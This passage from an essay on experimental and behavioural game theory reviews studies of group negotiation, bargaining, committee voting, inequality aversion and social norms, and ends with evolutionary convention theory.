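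Four of the five trips were strict equilibria, so Nash equilibrium did little to narrow the choice. Student 1's refusal to give way decided the outcome, but a single objector will not always be so stubborn. In an experiment by Bopp and Schnedler, even people with firm preferences went along with the group because they cared about the others, and they were more willing to do so when they had more power.

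### 75 negotiations and a calculated solution

Researchers at the same university later ran a larger experiment with 125 students in 25 groups of five. Each group made three imaginary choices: a trip, a language school and a new chief executive. The students privately ranked the options and the criteria for judging them, then negotiated for 15 minutes. The researchers then showed them a solution calculated from their rankings of the criteria, let them discuss it briefly and held a secret ballot. They counted a group as committed only if all five members voted for the agreement they had negotiated. If anyone dissented, the researchers imposed their own decision.

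The calculated solution was the option with the largest Nash product, so the experiment did not test the entropy-norm criterion.

| Result of the negotiation | Number | Kept in the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the calculated solution | 31 | 20 |
| Agreement on another option | 35 | 17 |
| No agreement | 9 | none |

The calculation matched the outcome in 31 of the 75 negotiations, or 41%. The researchers also report a match rate of 47%, which counts only the 66 negotiations that produced an agreement. Both figures are well above the 20% expected from picking one of five options at random, but any rule that favours options people like should beat random choice.

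Of the 37 agreements that groups kept, 20 (54%) matched the calculated solution. The students saw that solution before they voted, which weakens this evidence. Groups kept 65% of the agreements that matched it and 49% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. If the gap is real, some students may have voted for an agreement because they had just seen it presented as the result of a mathematical method. Students reported the most satisfaction and the strongest sense of justice when their group kept a matching agreement, but seeing the calculated solution first could explain that too. Also, students in groups that failed the ballot were rating a decision that the researchers had forced on them.

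The experiment also provides little evidence about which selection rule works best. The researchers compared the Nash product with a rule that selects the Nash equilibrium with the highest average utility. When that rule predicted the outcome correctly, the Nash product predicted the same equilibrium 87% of the time.

Leoneti and Gomes (2021), in *Modeling multicriteria group decision making as games from enhanced pairwise comparisons*, gave the same three choices to 20 new groups of five, which made 60 decisions and kept 31 of them in the ballot. They used these negotiations to compare the original utility formula with a revised one based on prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains. They also tested the Borda count, a voting method that gives each option points according to its place in each person's ranking.

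| Method | Decisions matched | Matched decisions that groups kept |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with the highest average utility, original formula | 31 (52%) | 20 |
| Equilibrium with the highest average utility, revised formula | 34 (57%) | 25 |
| Option with the highest average utility, revised formula | 38 (63%) | 27 |
| Borda count | 42 (70%) | 26 |

The Borda count matched the most decisions, although it involves no game theory. It had an advantage because it uses people's rankings of the options themselves, whereas the formulas infer what people want from their rankings of the criteria. The comparison is therefore a better test of the quality of the utilities than of the rules for choosing among equilibria. Leoneti and Gomes point out that the revised formula did better at identifying decisions that groups would keep, but its best version identified only one more than the Borda count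 did.

Dropping the requirement that the outcome be an equilibrium raised the revised formula's number of matches from 34 to 38. When a group must choose a single option, most options may be equilibria anyway, and the requirement sometimes excludes the one the group wants.

### Bargaining over money with free discussion

In experiments with real money, researchers don't have to infer payoffs from rankings. In *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) had 112 subjects play 22 bargaining games with changing partners. In each game, a pair had two minutes to agree on one of two or three contracts, each specifying both players' payoffs. They could chat and change their proposals as often as they liked. Agreements were binding, and pairs that failed to agree got nothing. Three of the games counted for money, at £1 for every 20 points.

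In twelve of the games, the pair could choose a contract that paid both players the same amount or one that paid one player 40 and the other 120. In six of these games, they could also choose a contract that swapped the 40 and the 120.

| Equal contract | Chose it over 40–120 | No agreement | Chose it over 40–120 and 120–40 | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80 | 93% | 5% | 95% | 2% |
| 70, 70 | 91% | 0% | 83% | 0% |
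| 60, 60 | 64% | 5% | 79% | 9% |
| 50, 50 | 32% | 9% | 46% | 11% |
| 40, 40 | 5% | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| 30, 30 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 13% |

Almost everyone chose the equal contract when it did not reduce the total payoff. Support fell gradually as the loss in total payoff grew, and almost no one chose the equal contract once it paid neither player more than the unequal one did.

These results help explain the choices in Game B, where 37% of students who couldn't communicate aimed for 40 each instead of 90 and 100. When Galeotti and colleagues offered pairs a similar choice between 50 each and a contract that paid 60 and 70, 98% took the unequal contract. The subjects and payoffs differ, but the contrast suggests that many students in Game B aimed for equality because they were unsure what the other player would do.

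The results are also hard to reconcile with Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution of the envy parameter α. In one game, pairs chose between 50 each and a contract that paid one player 60 and the other 240. The player offered 60 should prefer the equal contract if α is above 1/18, and should prefer that both get nothing if α is above 1/3. In the 1999 distribution, 70% of people are above both thresholds. Yet 55 of the 56 pairs agreed on 60 and 240, and nobody chose 50 each.

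Even when the poorer player had to give up 10 points, 61% of pairs chose payoffs of 40 and 240 over 50 each. As Galeotti and colleagues note, the poorer players in those pairs must have had an α below 0.2, or they would have refused to agree at all. Subjects changed roles from game to game, so some may have accepted a small payoff hoping for a large one later, but only about 6% of the conversations mentioned earlier or later games.

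Raising the richer player's payoff made the equal contract less popular. When the choice was between 50 each and a split of 40 and 70, 61% chose the equal contract. That share fell to 32% when the larger payoff was 120 and to 30% when it was 240. A typical pair therefore gave more weight to how much one of them could gain than to the gap between their payoffs.

### How the selection rules perform

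None of the simpler rules fits all of these choices. The sum rule predicts 40 and 120 over 70 each, but 91% of pairs chose 70 each. Maximin correctly predicts 70 each and 60 each, but it also predicts 50 each, which only 32% chose. The Nash product for selfish players switches from the equal contract to the unequal one when the equal payoff falls below about 69, but most pairs switched at a somewhat lower equal payoff.

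The gradual decline suggests that people's preferences differ. Galeotti and colleagues show that a population containing selfish, inequality-averse and altruistic players would produce it under either the Nash product or a rival bargaining rule that limits how far each player falls short of their best possible payoff.

The entropy-norm criterion makes no prediction in any of the 22 games, because the equal contract always ties with the unequal ones. For example, 80 each ties with a 40–120 split of the same total, although more than 90% of pairs were able to choose between them.

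Adding the mirror-image contract made equality more popular in several games. For example, 46% of pairs chose 50 each when there were two unequal contracts, compared with 32% when there was one. Across all the games, the figures were 40% and 35%. Galeotti and colleagues suggest that an equal contract gains support as a compromise when each unequal contract favours a different player. No rule that scores each contract separately can reproduce this effect. The entropy-norm criterion lets other options influence the choice, but in these games it gives a tie with or without the extra contract.

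Discussion also let players be fair in a new way. In a quarter of the games with two unequal contracts, pairs played rock-paper-scissors through the chat to decide who would get the larger payoff. Pairs reached nearly half of the unequal agreements in those games this way, and the losers almost always accepted the result, though they could have blocked it. When there was only one unequal contract, players hardly ever used rock-paper-scissors. Many players apparently value an equal chance at the larger payoff, a preference the Fehr-Schmidt function leaves out.

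### Bargaining without written messages

Even without chat, people can negotiate by making and changing offers. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, gave pairs 90 seconds to divide discs worth different amounts of money. Each player claimed discs by clicking them and immediately saw the other's claims. Each of the 312 subjects played 18 of the 30 games.

The experiment tested Schelling's argument that a focal point can influence a whole negotiation, even when the players can communicate. Just before a deadline, neither player has time to respond to the other, so the situation is like a game without communication. Players who expect a focal point to settle that final game have no reason to accept less beforehand than they would get in it.

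Isoni and colleagues placed some discs closer to one player than to the other, which suggested who should take them but did not affect the payoffs. When an equal division of all the money was possible, this cue had little influence. In two games where the cue suggested an unequal split, about 80% of pairs still divided the money equally.

The cue mattered more when an equal division was impossible. With one disc worth £6 and another worth £5, 97% of pairs divided them, and the player closer to the £6 disc got it in 60% of those cases. With discs worth £8 and £3, the cue had no clear effect, and 24% of pairs failed to agree. Envy could account for some of these failures, since a player with an α above 0.6, as 40% of people have in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, would rather both get nothing than accept £3 while the other gets £8. But some pairs must have failed simply because both players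 held out for the £8.

### Committees that vote

Under majority rule, an outcome, fair or unfair, needs only enough support to win a vote. Researchers usually compare a committee's choice with the core, the set of options that no majority would want to replace. For selfish voters, a core option is the counterpart of a stable equilibrium in the other games.

In an experiment by Eavey and Miller (1984), committees of three met face to face to choose one of ten options. The core option paid the members $19.60, $12.45 and $2.65. Another option paid $12.20 each, and eight of the ten committees chose it. The deciding member had to give up only 25 cents to vote for equality. In a similar experiment where fairness cost one member $7, only five of twelve committees chose an option outside the core.

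Sauermann and Kaiser (2010), in *Taking Others into Account*, point out that the equal option in Eavey and Miller's experiment also had the largest total and the highest minimum payoff. Members weren't told one another's payoffs, but they may have learned something about them from gestures and tone of voice. To remove these uncertainties, Sauermann and Kaiser had 120 students vote anonymously by computer, without discussion. Committees of five chose among eight options, and everyone could see all the payoffs. They voted until at least three members chose the same option, which took about two ballots on average. Membership changed after every decision.

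The committees chose the core option in 69% of 480 decisions, but the rate varied from 0% to 100% depending on the payoffs. The more unequal the core option was, the less often they chose it (a correlation of −0.59). In one set of payoffs, the core option had the largest total of all eight but was extremely unequal, and no committee chose it. Across the 20 sets in which the total varied, the core option's total had no significant effect on how often committees chose it.

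Sauermann and Kaiser conclude that Bolton and Ockenfels's model, in which people care about their own share, explains the choices best. It fitted the data better than general equality did, but the comparison was not entirely neutral, because Sauermann and Kaiser had designed the payoffs mainly to test that model. Concern for fairness also didn't lead to consensus, as bare majorities of three made 88% of the decisions.

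Voting creates a difficulty when a group divides a fixed sum, because some majority can usually gain by changing the division. Suppose three people share $90 equally, and two of them propose to take $45 each. A Fehr-Schmidt player in that pair gets a utility of 45 − 22.5β instead of 30, and so will accept if β is below 2/3. The person left out can then offer one of the pair $50 and keep $40, which a player with β below 2/3 will also accept. The group may never settle on a division.

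If at least two of the three have a β above 2/3, no majority will leave the equal division. A model by Frohlich and Oppenheimer (2007), which Sauermann and Kaiser describe, gives a similar result for larger groups. In that model, whether a just division lasts depends on the median voter, whose concern for justice is in the middle of the group. How much concern this voter needs depends heavily on the utility function. In Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution, nobody has a β above 0.6, so the equal division in the example would never be stable.

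### Designing a better test

To test a selection rule convincingly, researchers need utilities that don't come from the decision the rule is meant to predict. They can assign each member a money payoff for every option, as Sauermann and Kaiser did, and measure envy and guilt before the group meets. Woon, Ilin and colleagues (2018) measured social preferences in an experiment on discussion and majority voting. They also varied how hard it was for a majority to coordinate on an unfair allocation, which let them distinguish discussion that persuades people to be fair from discussion that helps a majority organise against everyone else.

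The options should be ones for which rival rules predict different choices. For example, when a third option of 5 each is added to the two equilibria of Game B, the entropy-norm criterion selects 40 each and the simpler rules do not. The bargaining results suggest that almost every pair would choose 90 and 100, which would count heavily against the criterion as a prediction. Two more choices separate the sum rule, maximin and the Nash product. Only the sum rule selects the unequal contract 40–120 over 70 each, and only maximin selects 60 each over 40–120. Groups of five would need similar sets of options with payoffs for every member.

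Another useful test is to change how fair an outcome is without changing what selfish players would do. In *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, Sauermann had five-member committees vote on points on a map, with each member earning more the closer the result was to their own ideal point. Sauermann kept the region where self-interested, strategic voters should end up fixed and varied whether its payoffs were equal, so any resulting change in the committees' choices would point to a concern for fairness.

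Researchers should record the rule's prediction before the group votes and keep it hidden until the vote is over. To test whether advice itself changes behaviour, they could show the rule's recommendation to a second set of groups and a randomly chosen option, presented in the same way, to a third. If groups are as likely to keep an agreement that matches the random option as one that matches the rule's, the endorsement matters more than the rule. Members should also have a real chance to gain money by breaking the agreement, since a vote about an imaginary trip has no financial consequences for them.

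Researchers need more groups to detect a smaller difference. Suppose two rules always predict different choices and every group follows one or the other. If groups follow the better rule 75% of the time, about 30 groups give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If groups follow it only 60% of the time, researchers need about 190. Three decisions by the same five people don't count as three groups, because one stubborn member can affect them all.

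## Telling a preference for fairness from a social norm

In Game A, 77% of students aimed for the equal equilibrium. Envy could explain this, because even a mild dislike of being behind makes R2 the better choice for Row. But selfish students who correctly predicted the other side's choices would have aimed for it too. About 76% of Column players chose C2, so a Row player would earn about 100 points on average from R2 but only 75 from R1. Column players would also have earned more on average from C2, given what Row players chose.

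Players may therefore reach an equal outcome because they dislike inequality, because equality stands out and they expect one another to choose it, or because they follow a social norm, a shared expectation about how people should and will behave. All three explanations fit the choices in Game A, but they predict different behavior if the game changes.

### What would change Row's choice

Suppose Row plays R2 in Game A. How Row responds to a change depends on the reason for that choice.

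| Change | Row dislikes inequality | Row finds equality focal | Row follows a norm of equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payoffs rise tenfold | no effect | no effect | Row may abandon the norm if following it costs money |
| The strategies get new labels | no effect | Row may switch if the labels make the other equilibrium stand out | Row may switch if the labels suggest a different norm |
| Nobody can find out what Row chose | no effect | no effect | Row may switch if fear of disapproval upheld the norm |
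| Row learns that nearly all Columns play C1 | Row still plays R2 | Row switches to R1 | Row switches if the norm holds only when others follow it |
| A computer that earns nothing plays C1 | Row switches to R1 | Row switches to R1 | Row may keep playing R2 out of habit |

The entries for an inequality-averse Row assume an α above 1/13, which makes R2 dominant. When inequality aversion leaves two equilibria, labels can also affect inequality-averse players by changing what they expect of each other.

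The two explanations differ most in how Row responds to beliefs about Column. A selfish Row who believes that 95% of Columns play C1 expects 75 from R1 and 72 from R2, and so should switch to R1. For a Row with the same belief and an α of 0.5, R1 is worth only about 44, because it usually leaves Row 65 points behind, while R2 is still worth 72.

### The case for social norms

In *Experimental economics*, the published version of their critique of Fehr and Schmidt, Binmore and Shaked (2010) prefer to explain fair behaviour by norms. They think that people bring many norms to the laboratory and that the way the experimenter presents a game triggers one of them. The norm lasts if it leads to behaviour near an equilibrium of the money game. Otherwise, subjects gradually learn to play an equilibrium.

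The prisoner's dilemma fits this account. In their rejoinder to critics, also called *Experimental Economics*, Binmore and Shaked report that fewer than half of inexperienced subjects defect, but about 90% do after ten or so trials. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium of the money game, so a norm of cooperation weakens as subjects gain experience.

Binmore argues that fair offers persist in the ultimatum game because any division of the money can be a Nash equilibrium, even if both players are selfish. If responders reject anything below half, proposers do best to offer half, and responders then never have to reject anything. Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, gives an example where a proposer divides four euros either equally or three to one. Suppose that 90% of proposers make the equal offer and 90% of responders reject the unequal one. A proposer who breaks the norm earns 30 cents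 on average instead of two euros, and so quickly learns to follow it. A responder who breaks the norm by accepting everything gains only 10 cents on average, because unequal offers are rare.

Responders therefore have very little incentive to stop rejecting unfair offers. *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way* (Binmore and Swierzbinski, 2006) describes a simulation in which a population that began near a very lopsided division took about 5,000 rounds to move away from it, while experiments often last about ten rounds.

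Binmore and Swierzbinski make a similar point about public goods games with punishment. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, a lone enforcer in Fehr and Gächter's experiment needs an α above 1.5. But if everyone punishes only the worst free rider, each punisher pays a small part of the cost, and even a slight liking for punishing bad behaviour is enough. Nobody wants to be the worst free rider, so everyone contributes. High contributions therefore don't show that anyone strongly dislikes inequality.

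In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) argues that fairness norms evolved to select one of the many efficient equilibria of the "game of life", people's repeated dealings with one another. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a 2025 article on theories of moral judgement, explains that Binmore thinks people judge fairness by working out what they would agree to if they didn't know whose position they would end up in. In *Social norms or social preferences?*, Binmore (2010) adds that these norms evolved for games that economists seldom study in laboratories.

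This theory doesn't require people to calculate their interests. Andreozzi repeats Binmore's example of a shopkeeper who hands a boy the sweets the boy has paid for. The shopkeeper may sincerely believe this is right. Game theory explains why the belief survives, since cheating the boy would harm the shopkeeper's reputation by more than the sweets are worth to him. But the theory explains less about why a norm motivates anyone. In *Norms as Equilibria*, Lahno (2016) surveys accounts that treat norms as ways of selecting equilibria and concludes that traditional rational-choice theory cannot fully explain this motivation.

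### Training people to expect an unequal division

Binmore and Swierzbinski also describe an experiment meant to create a norm in the laboratory. Two players bargained over a set of possible divisions, and every delay reduced what they could get. A theory by the economist Ariel Rubinstein predicts that the more patient player will do better in such a game. Binmore and Swierzbinski set the reductions from delay so that the theory predicted payoffs of 8 and 2 in some sessions and 4 each in others.

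Subjects first played eight practice rounds against a computer that steered them towards one of these two divisions. They then played 16 games against other people, with a new opponent each time. If training had created a norm that lasted only near an equilibrium, subjects should have kept the practised division when it matched the theory's prediction and drifted away from it when it didn't.

When the theory predicted equality, subjects who had practised 8 and 2 moved steadily towards 4 each. But when it predicted 8 and 2, subjects who had practised 4 each hardly moved. Those who had practised 8 and 2 started by expecting a little over 7 for the stronger player and hardly moved closer to 8.

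Equal divisions were therefore harder to unlearn than unequal ones. Binmore and Swierzbinski suggest that some subjects are slow to learn that a fair outcome from their past doesn't suit the new game. That is plausible, but a mild dislike of inequality would produce the same pattern. The experiment doesn't settle why people hold on to an equal division, though it does show that they can learn to abandon an unequal one.

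### Can a norm explain anything?

Fehr and Schmidt object that Binmore and Shaked do not list the norms that affect behaviour or explain which presentation triggers which norm. Someone who has already seen the result can always find a norm to fit it.

Their example compares the ultimatum game with the market in which several proposers compete to make an offer to one responder. Any division can be a Nash equilibrium in either game. A norm theorist could therefore explain equal splits in both, unequal splits in both, or any difference between them. The Fehr-Schmidt model predicts that nobody will offer more than half in the ultimatum game and that at least two proposers will offer everything in the market. Experiments could have contradicted either prediction.

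This is a strong objection to the norm account as Binmore and Shaked state it. But the market prediction doesn't come from the Fehr-Schmidt utility function. In the other equilibria of the market, the responder would have to turn down an offer for being too generous. Fehr and Schmidt exclude such equilibria by allowing only threats that a player would carry out. Under the same requirement, selfish proposers would also offer everything.

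The objection also applies to Fehr and Schmidt's own model when the utility game has many equilibria. In the public-goods game with punishment, a group with enough enforcers can contribute anything from nothing to its whole endowment in equilibrium. Binmore and Shaked pointed out that people contribute more when groups stay together than when the members change, and that Fehr and Schmidt had used only the higher figures. Fehr and Schmidt replied that lower contributions would also be consistent with their model. That is true, but they criticise the norm account for the same flexibility. To predict full contribution, they had to assume that players would find it focal.

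Their reply therefore works best where inequality aversion leaves a single equilibrium, as it does in Game A with the 1999 distribution. The model can fail such tests, as it did in the Osaka experiment, where far more people accepted large inequalities than the distribution allows. In Game B, both equilibria survive, so something else, perhaps a norm, has to select between them. The two accounts are compatible, since preferences can determine which equilibria exist and a norm can then lead people to one of them. In their rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked themselves call both social preferences and social norms "real phenomena".

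### Measuring norms before predicting behaviour

Norm theorists can answer Fehr and Schmidt's objection by measuring the norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Krupka and Weber introduced a way to do this in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2008). Subjects read about a situation and rate how socially appropriate each possible action is. They earn money if their rating matches the one most others gave, so they have reason to report what they think is the general view rather than their own.

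Krupka and Weber then combined these ratings with a desire for money to predict choices in several versions of the dictator game. Suppose that ratings run from −1 to 1, and that a dictator with $10 values each unit of appropriateness at $3. If people rate an equal split at 1 and keeping everything at −1, the equal split is worth $5 + $3 = $8 and keeping everything is worth $10 − $3 = $7, so the dictator splits the money. If describing the same choice differently raises the rating for keeping everything to 0, that option is worth $10 and the dictator keeps the money. The Fehr-Schmidt function predicts no change, because the payoffs are the same.

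With $100 and the original ratings, this dictator would also keep everything, since $97 is more than $53. A dictator with a β above 0.5 would give half of any sum. Larger stakes can therefore help distinguish a preference from a norm, unless people value the norm more when more money is involved.

Krupka and Weber's ratings predicted how small changes in context would affect behaviour. *Norms Make Preferences Social* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2015) cites similar evidence that dictators' gifts depend on who is watching. A utility function based only on payoffs can't explain this.

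In Capraro and Rand's *Do the right thing*, one person chooses between 13 units each for three people and a less equal option with a larger total. Capraro and Rand varied how they described the options while keeping the payoffs the same, and compared people's choices with how generous the same people were in a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game. The relationship between generosity and choice depended on the description. They conclude that generous people want to do what is right, rather than specifically to promote equality or efficiency.

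In the rating method, subjects play a coordination game that may have several equilibria, so their ratings may match for reasons unrelated to a norm. Subjects who will themselves play the game they are rating may also distort their ratings to justify what they want to do. Asking people who have no stake in that game can reduce this problem. Recent users of the method consider it reliable. For example, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) uses it to compare what people consider appropriate when a person plays the ultimatum game and when a language model plays on that person's behalf.

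Ratings still don't show why people approve of an action. For example, they may approve of equal splits because they dislike inequality. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a norm provided they expect others to follow it and to think that everyone should. *Fairness and Social Norms* (2022), a commentary on this theory, accepts much of it but argues that it can't explain the ultimatum game results without a separate theory of fairness.

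### Deriving a norm from the payoffs

In *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2020) try to predict the norm itself. In their theory, the more dissatisfied players are with an outcome, the less appropriate it is, and their dissatisfaction depends on how much more they could have had in other outcomes.

We can apply a simple version to Game A by treating money as utility and measuring each player's dissatisfaction as the sum of how much more every other cell would have paid them. Total dissatisfaction is 30 points at the equal equilibrium, all of it Column's, and 35 at the unequal one, all of it Row's, so the equal equilibrium is slightly more appropriate. In Game B, total dissatisfaction is zero at the equilibrium that pays 90 and 100, and 110 at the one that pays 40 each. These rankings match what most students chose in both games.

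The same calculation fails in the game where one equilibrium pays each player 120 and the other pays them 90 and 160. Dissatisfaction is 40 at the equal equilibrium and 30 at the unequal one, yet 82.5% of choices matched the equal equilibrium. A more elaborate version might do better, for example by accounting for the equal equilibrium also being risk dominant. Still, the wrong prediction shows that this norm theory can be proven wrong, as Fehr and Schmidt demanded.

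### Does a person's envy carry over to other games?

If envy and guilt are stable traits, measuring them in one game should help predict what a person does in another. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) tested this in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* with 61 students, none of them studying economics. They used ultimatum and dictator games to measure α and β. They also had the same students make ultimatum offers, contribute to a two-person public good, and play both roles in a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The students didn't learn what others had chosen until the end.

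| Choice | Students the model expects to make it | Students who made it | Among those the model picks out | Among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Defect after the first player cooperates | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |
| Cooperate when moving first | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |

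The first row leaves out two students who offered more than half. The model also allows people with a low β to offer half if they fear rejection. Its prediction for first movers assumes that they know how guilty second movers feel.

In three of the four cases, the model predicted roughly how many students would make a choice, but the students predicted to make it were not significantly more likely to do so than the rest. For example, the model predicted that 20 students would contribute nothing, and 17 did, but only seven of those 17 were among the 20. In the fourth case, the response to a cooperative first move, the model underestimated defection by almost half, but students with a low β did defect more often than the rest.

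These results suggest caution about aggregate tests of the model, including the comparison with recommendations in Istanbul. A distribution of α and β can match the share of people who make a choice without explaining why they make it. But the results don't show that people lack stable preferences, because each student made only one decision in most roles, and a single decision is a noisy measure. With 61 students, the study could also have missed a moderate relationship. Hedegaard and colleagues (2021), cited in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, found that people's preferences over distributions were stable across games and over time.

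Blanco and colleagues found a pattern that inequality aversion doesn't explain. Nine students offered half, cooperated in both roles of the prisoner's dilemma and contributed at least half of their endowment, while eleven did none of these. Blanco and colleagues think both groups may recognise a norm of cooperating and expecting cooperation in return, but that only the nine follow it.

### What people expect of others

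Students who cooperated as second movers were also more likely to cooperate as first movers, which envy and guilt can't easily explain. A likelier reason is that people expect others to act as they would, so someone who would repay cooperation expects others to repay it too. When Blanco and colleagues asked subjects about their expectations in a separate study, this tendency accounted for most of the link between the two choices.

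Expectations also matter in repeated games. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* cites Gill and Rosokha (2024), who found that beliefs about a partner strongly predicted cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and became more accurate with experience. Self-confirming expectations can lead equally altruistic groups to cooperate at very different rates, so a difference in behaviour between two populations is weak evidence that their preferences differ.

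Researchers can measure preferences more accurately if they record beliefs alongside choices, because a proposer who offers half may be generous or may only expect responders to reject anything less. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) draws on an experiment by van Leeuwen and Alger in which 136 subjects, mostly students, played 18 games and reported what they expected others to do. Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated each subject's envy, guilt, and moral concern for what would happen if everybody acted the same way. The 2025 paper uses the estimates for 96 of the subjects to predict what each would offer in an ultimatum game and which offers each would reject. Researchers can then check such predictions against new choices, which is a harder test than fitting a model to choices already made.

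### Playing against a computer

Andreozzi describes an experiment by Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016) on conditional cooperation, the willingness to contribute to a public good if others do. Earlier experiments had classified more than half of subjects as conditional cooperators. Burton-Chellew and colleagues asked some subjects how much they would contribute when grouped with computers, which contributed at random and had no payoffs to envy or intentions to reward. Many of these subjects still contributed more when the computers did.

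Neither inequality aversion nor a wish to return a favour explains this. Burton-Chellew and colleagues conclude that the subjects were confused about the game. A habit of matching others' contributions would also fit the result, and that is close to what Binmore means by a norm that the game's presentation triggers.

Confusion and habit should both fade with practice. Andreozzi and colleagues (2020) asked the usual questions in every round instead of only at the start. Most subjects were conditional cooperators in the early rounds, but by the tenth round about 60% answered as purely selfish players would.

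Learning doesn't easily explain the "restart effect". When experimenters put subjects into new groups after cooperation has collapsed, contributions rise again before falling. People who had learned that contributing loses them money should not start contributing again. If they are conditional cooperators, a new group gives them a reason to try again. Andreozzi replies on Binmore's behalf that contributing briefly at each restart costs only a few cents, so subjects have little incentive to stop. This is possible, but small losses explain only why the behaviour lasts, not why it returns with each new group.

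### A hint from two coordination games

López-Pérez and colleagues looked for signs of inequality aversion by comparing one game from each of their experiments. In the first game, where the equilibrium payoffs are 120 and 100 or 190 and 95, mild envy is enough to make a Column player aim for the more equal equilibrium whatever Row does. In the second, where they are 75 each or 70 and 40, no amount of envy is enough. If envy were the main reason for choosing the more equal equilibrium, the students should have chosen it less often in the second game. The shares choosing it were 59.5% in the first game and 55.3% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

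López-Pérez and colleagues take this as a hint that a stable dislike of inequality is not the main reason people choose equal outcomes. But they warn that the comparison isn't a clean test, since inequality-averse players could still choose either equilibrium in the second game. The equal equilibrium in that game also paid both players more, which gave selfish students a reason to choose it too.

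Their other results suggest a larger role for preferences. Across all the games, students chose equality much less often in the second experiment, where envy seldom or never made it a dominant choice. However, equality was also riskier there. In the same experiment, students who always took the most money for themselves in four hypothetical choices chose equality less often in the real games. They may have cared less about equality, or they may have been better at spotting the profitable choice, since aiming for equality was rarely profitable in those games.

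### A test for Game A

A researcher could separate the explanations by measuring preferences, beliefs and norms independently and then changing one feature of Game A at a time.

To measure the relevant preference, the researcher could ask each Row, well before the game, whether they would rather receive 75 while a stranger receives 140, or have both receive 70. Row faces the same payoffs in the game when Column plays C1, but here Row doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. A few similar choices with different amounts would reduce the effect of mistakes. People who will not play could rate how appropriate R1 and R2 are, using Krupka and Weber's method.

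In the game itself, the researcher should pay Rows for accurately predicting what share of Columns will play C1. A selfish Row plays R2 unless she expects that share to be above 7/8, so R2 is evidence of envy only when Row's prediction is above 7/8. Few Rows will predict a share that high, so the researcher should also ask them what they would do if Column had already chosen C1. Asking half the subjects for their predictions before they play and the other half afterward would show whether the question affects their choices.

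The next step is to change Column's payoff at the unequal equilibrium from 140 to 78. Row's payoffs stay the same, but the gap between the players' payoffs there falls from 65 points to 3, and the α needed to prefer 70 each rises from 1/13 to 5/3. Under Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution of α, the share of Rows who would choose R2 in response to C1 should fall from 70% to 10%. A Row who insists on equal shares as a matter of principle has no reason to switch away from R2. The researcher must fix or measure Row's beliefs about Column's choice, since the change also makes C1 less attractive to Column.

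Finally, the researcher could replace Column in two ways and tell Row in each case that the choice was C1.

| Who chooses C1 | Who gets Column's payoff | Possible reasons for Row to play R2 |
|---|---|---|
| a person | that person | envy, retaliation, a norm or confusion |
| a computer | a person | envy, a norm or confusion |
| a computer | nobody | habit or confusion |

If Rows play R2 less often when a computer makes Column's choice but a person still receives Column's payoff, retaliation probably explains the difference. If they play it even less often when nobody receives that payoff, this would point to envy or to a norm about how to treat other people. The ratings can help separate these two, especially if a new description of the game changes what people consider appropriate but not the payoffs. If Rows then change their choices even when they know that Column has played C1, a norm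 is the better explanation. If they change only when they have to guess Column's choice, the description has probably changed what they expect Column to do.

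## Predicting where repeated play settles in the long run

In most of the experiments so far, people played a game once or a few dozen times, but landlords and tenants may strike the same kind of bargain for generations, with newcomers mostly copying their predecessors. A convention is an equilibrium that everyone in a population plays and expects others to play. Populations sometimes move from one convention to another, so predicting long-run play requires working out which convention a population will follow most of the time.

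### Counting the mistakes needed to leave a convention

*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) shows how to predict where repeated play settles in the long run when players know very little about the game. Each player has incomplete information about past play, chooses the best response to what they know, and occasionally makes a mistake. Without mistakes, a population that has reached a convention stays there forever. But if enough people make the same mistake at once, the best response for the people they meet changes, and the population may move to another convention.

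Suppose 100 tenants and 100 landlords meet in random pairs every season. Each person insists on either an unequal contract or an equal one, and if the two disagree, neither gets anything. Economists call this a contract game.

| | Landlord: unequal | Landlord: equal |
|---|---|---|
| **Tenant: unequal** | 20, 70 | 0, 0 |
| **Tenant: equal** | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |

Both contracts are strict equilibria. Suppose everyone has been using the unequal one, and then a share q of landlords offer the equal one by mistake. A tenant expects 20(1 − q) from the unequal contract and 50q from the equal one, so tenants will switch to the equal contract if q is above 20/70. This takes 29 landlords making the mistake. The same calculation gives the other thresholds.

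| Change of convention | Mistakes needed if landlords err | Mistakes needed if tenants err |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal to equal | 29 | 59 |
| Equal to unequal | 72 | 42 |

Leaving the unequal convention takes at least 29 simultaneous mistakes, and leaving the equal one takes at least 42. If each person errs independently with probability ε, the chance that 29 particular people all err at once is ε²⁹, compared with ε⁴² for 42 people. As ε shrinks, the second probability becomes negligible relative to the first, so the population spends nearly all its time at the equal convention. A convention is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there stays above zero as ε approaches zero.

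With two contracts and equally large groups, this method always agrees with risk dominance. Players earn nothing if they choose different contracts, so each player's loss from deviating equals their payoff. The product of these losses is 1,400 for the unequal contract and 2,500 for the equal one, so the equal contract is risk dominant. But players don't have to calculate risk or even know what the other side earns.

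### Fairly equal divisions without a taste for fairness

In *Conventional Contracts*, Young (1998) applied the method to games with many possible contracts. He found that the population tends to settle on efficient contracts that avoid extreme divisions. If the possible divisions form a convex set, it settles on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

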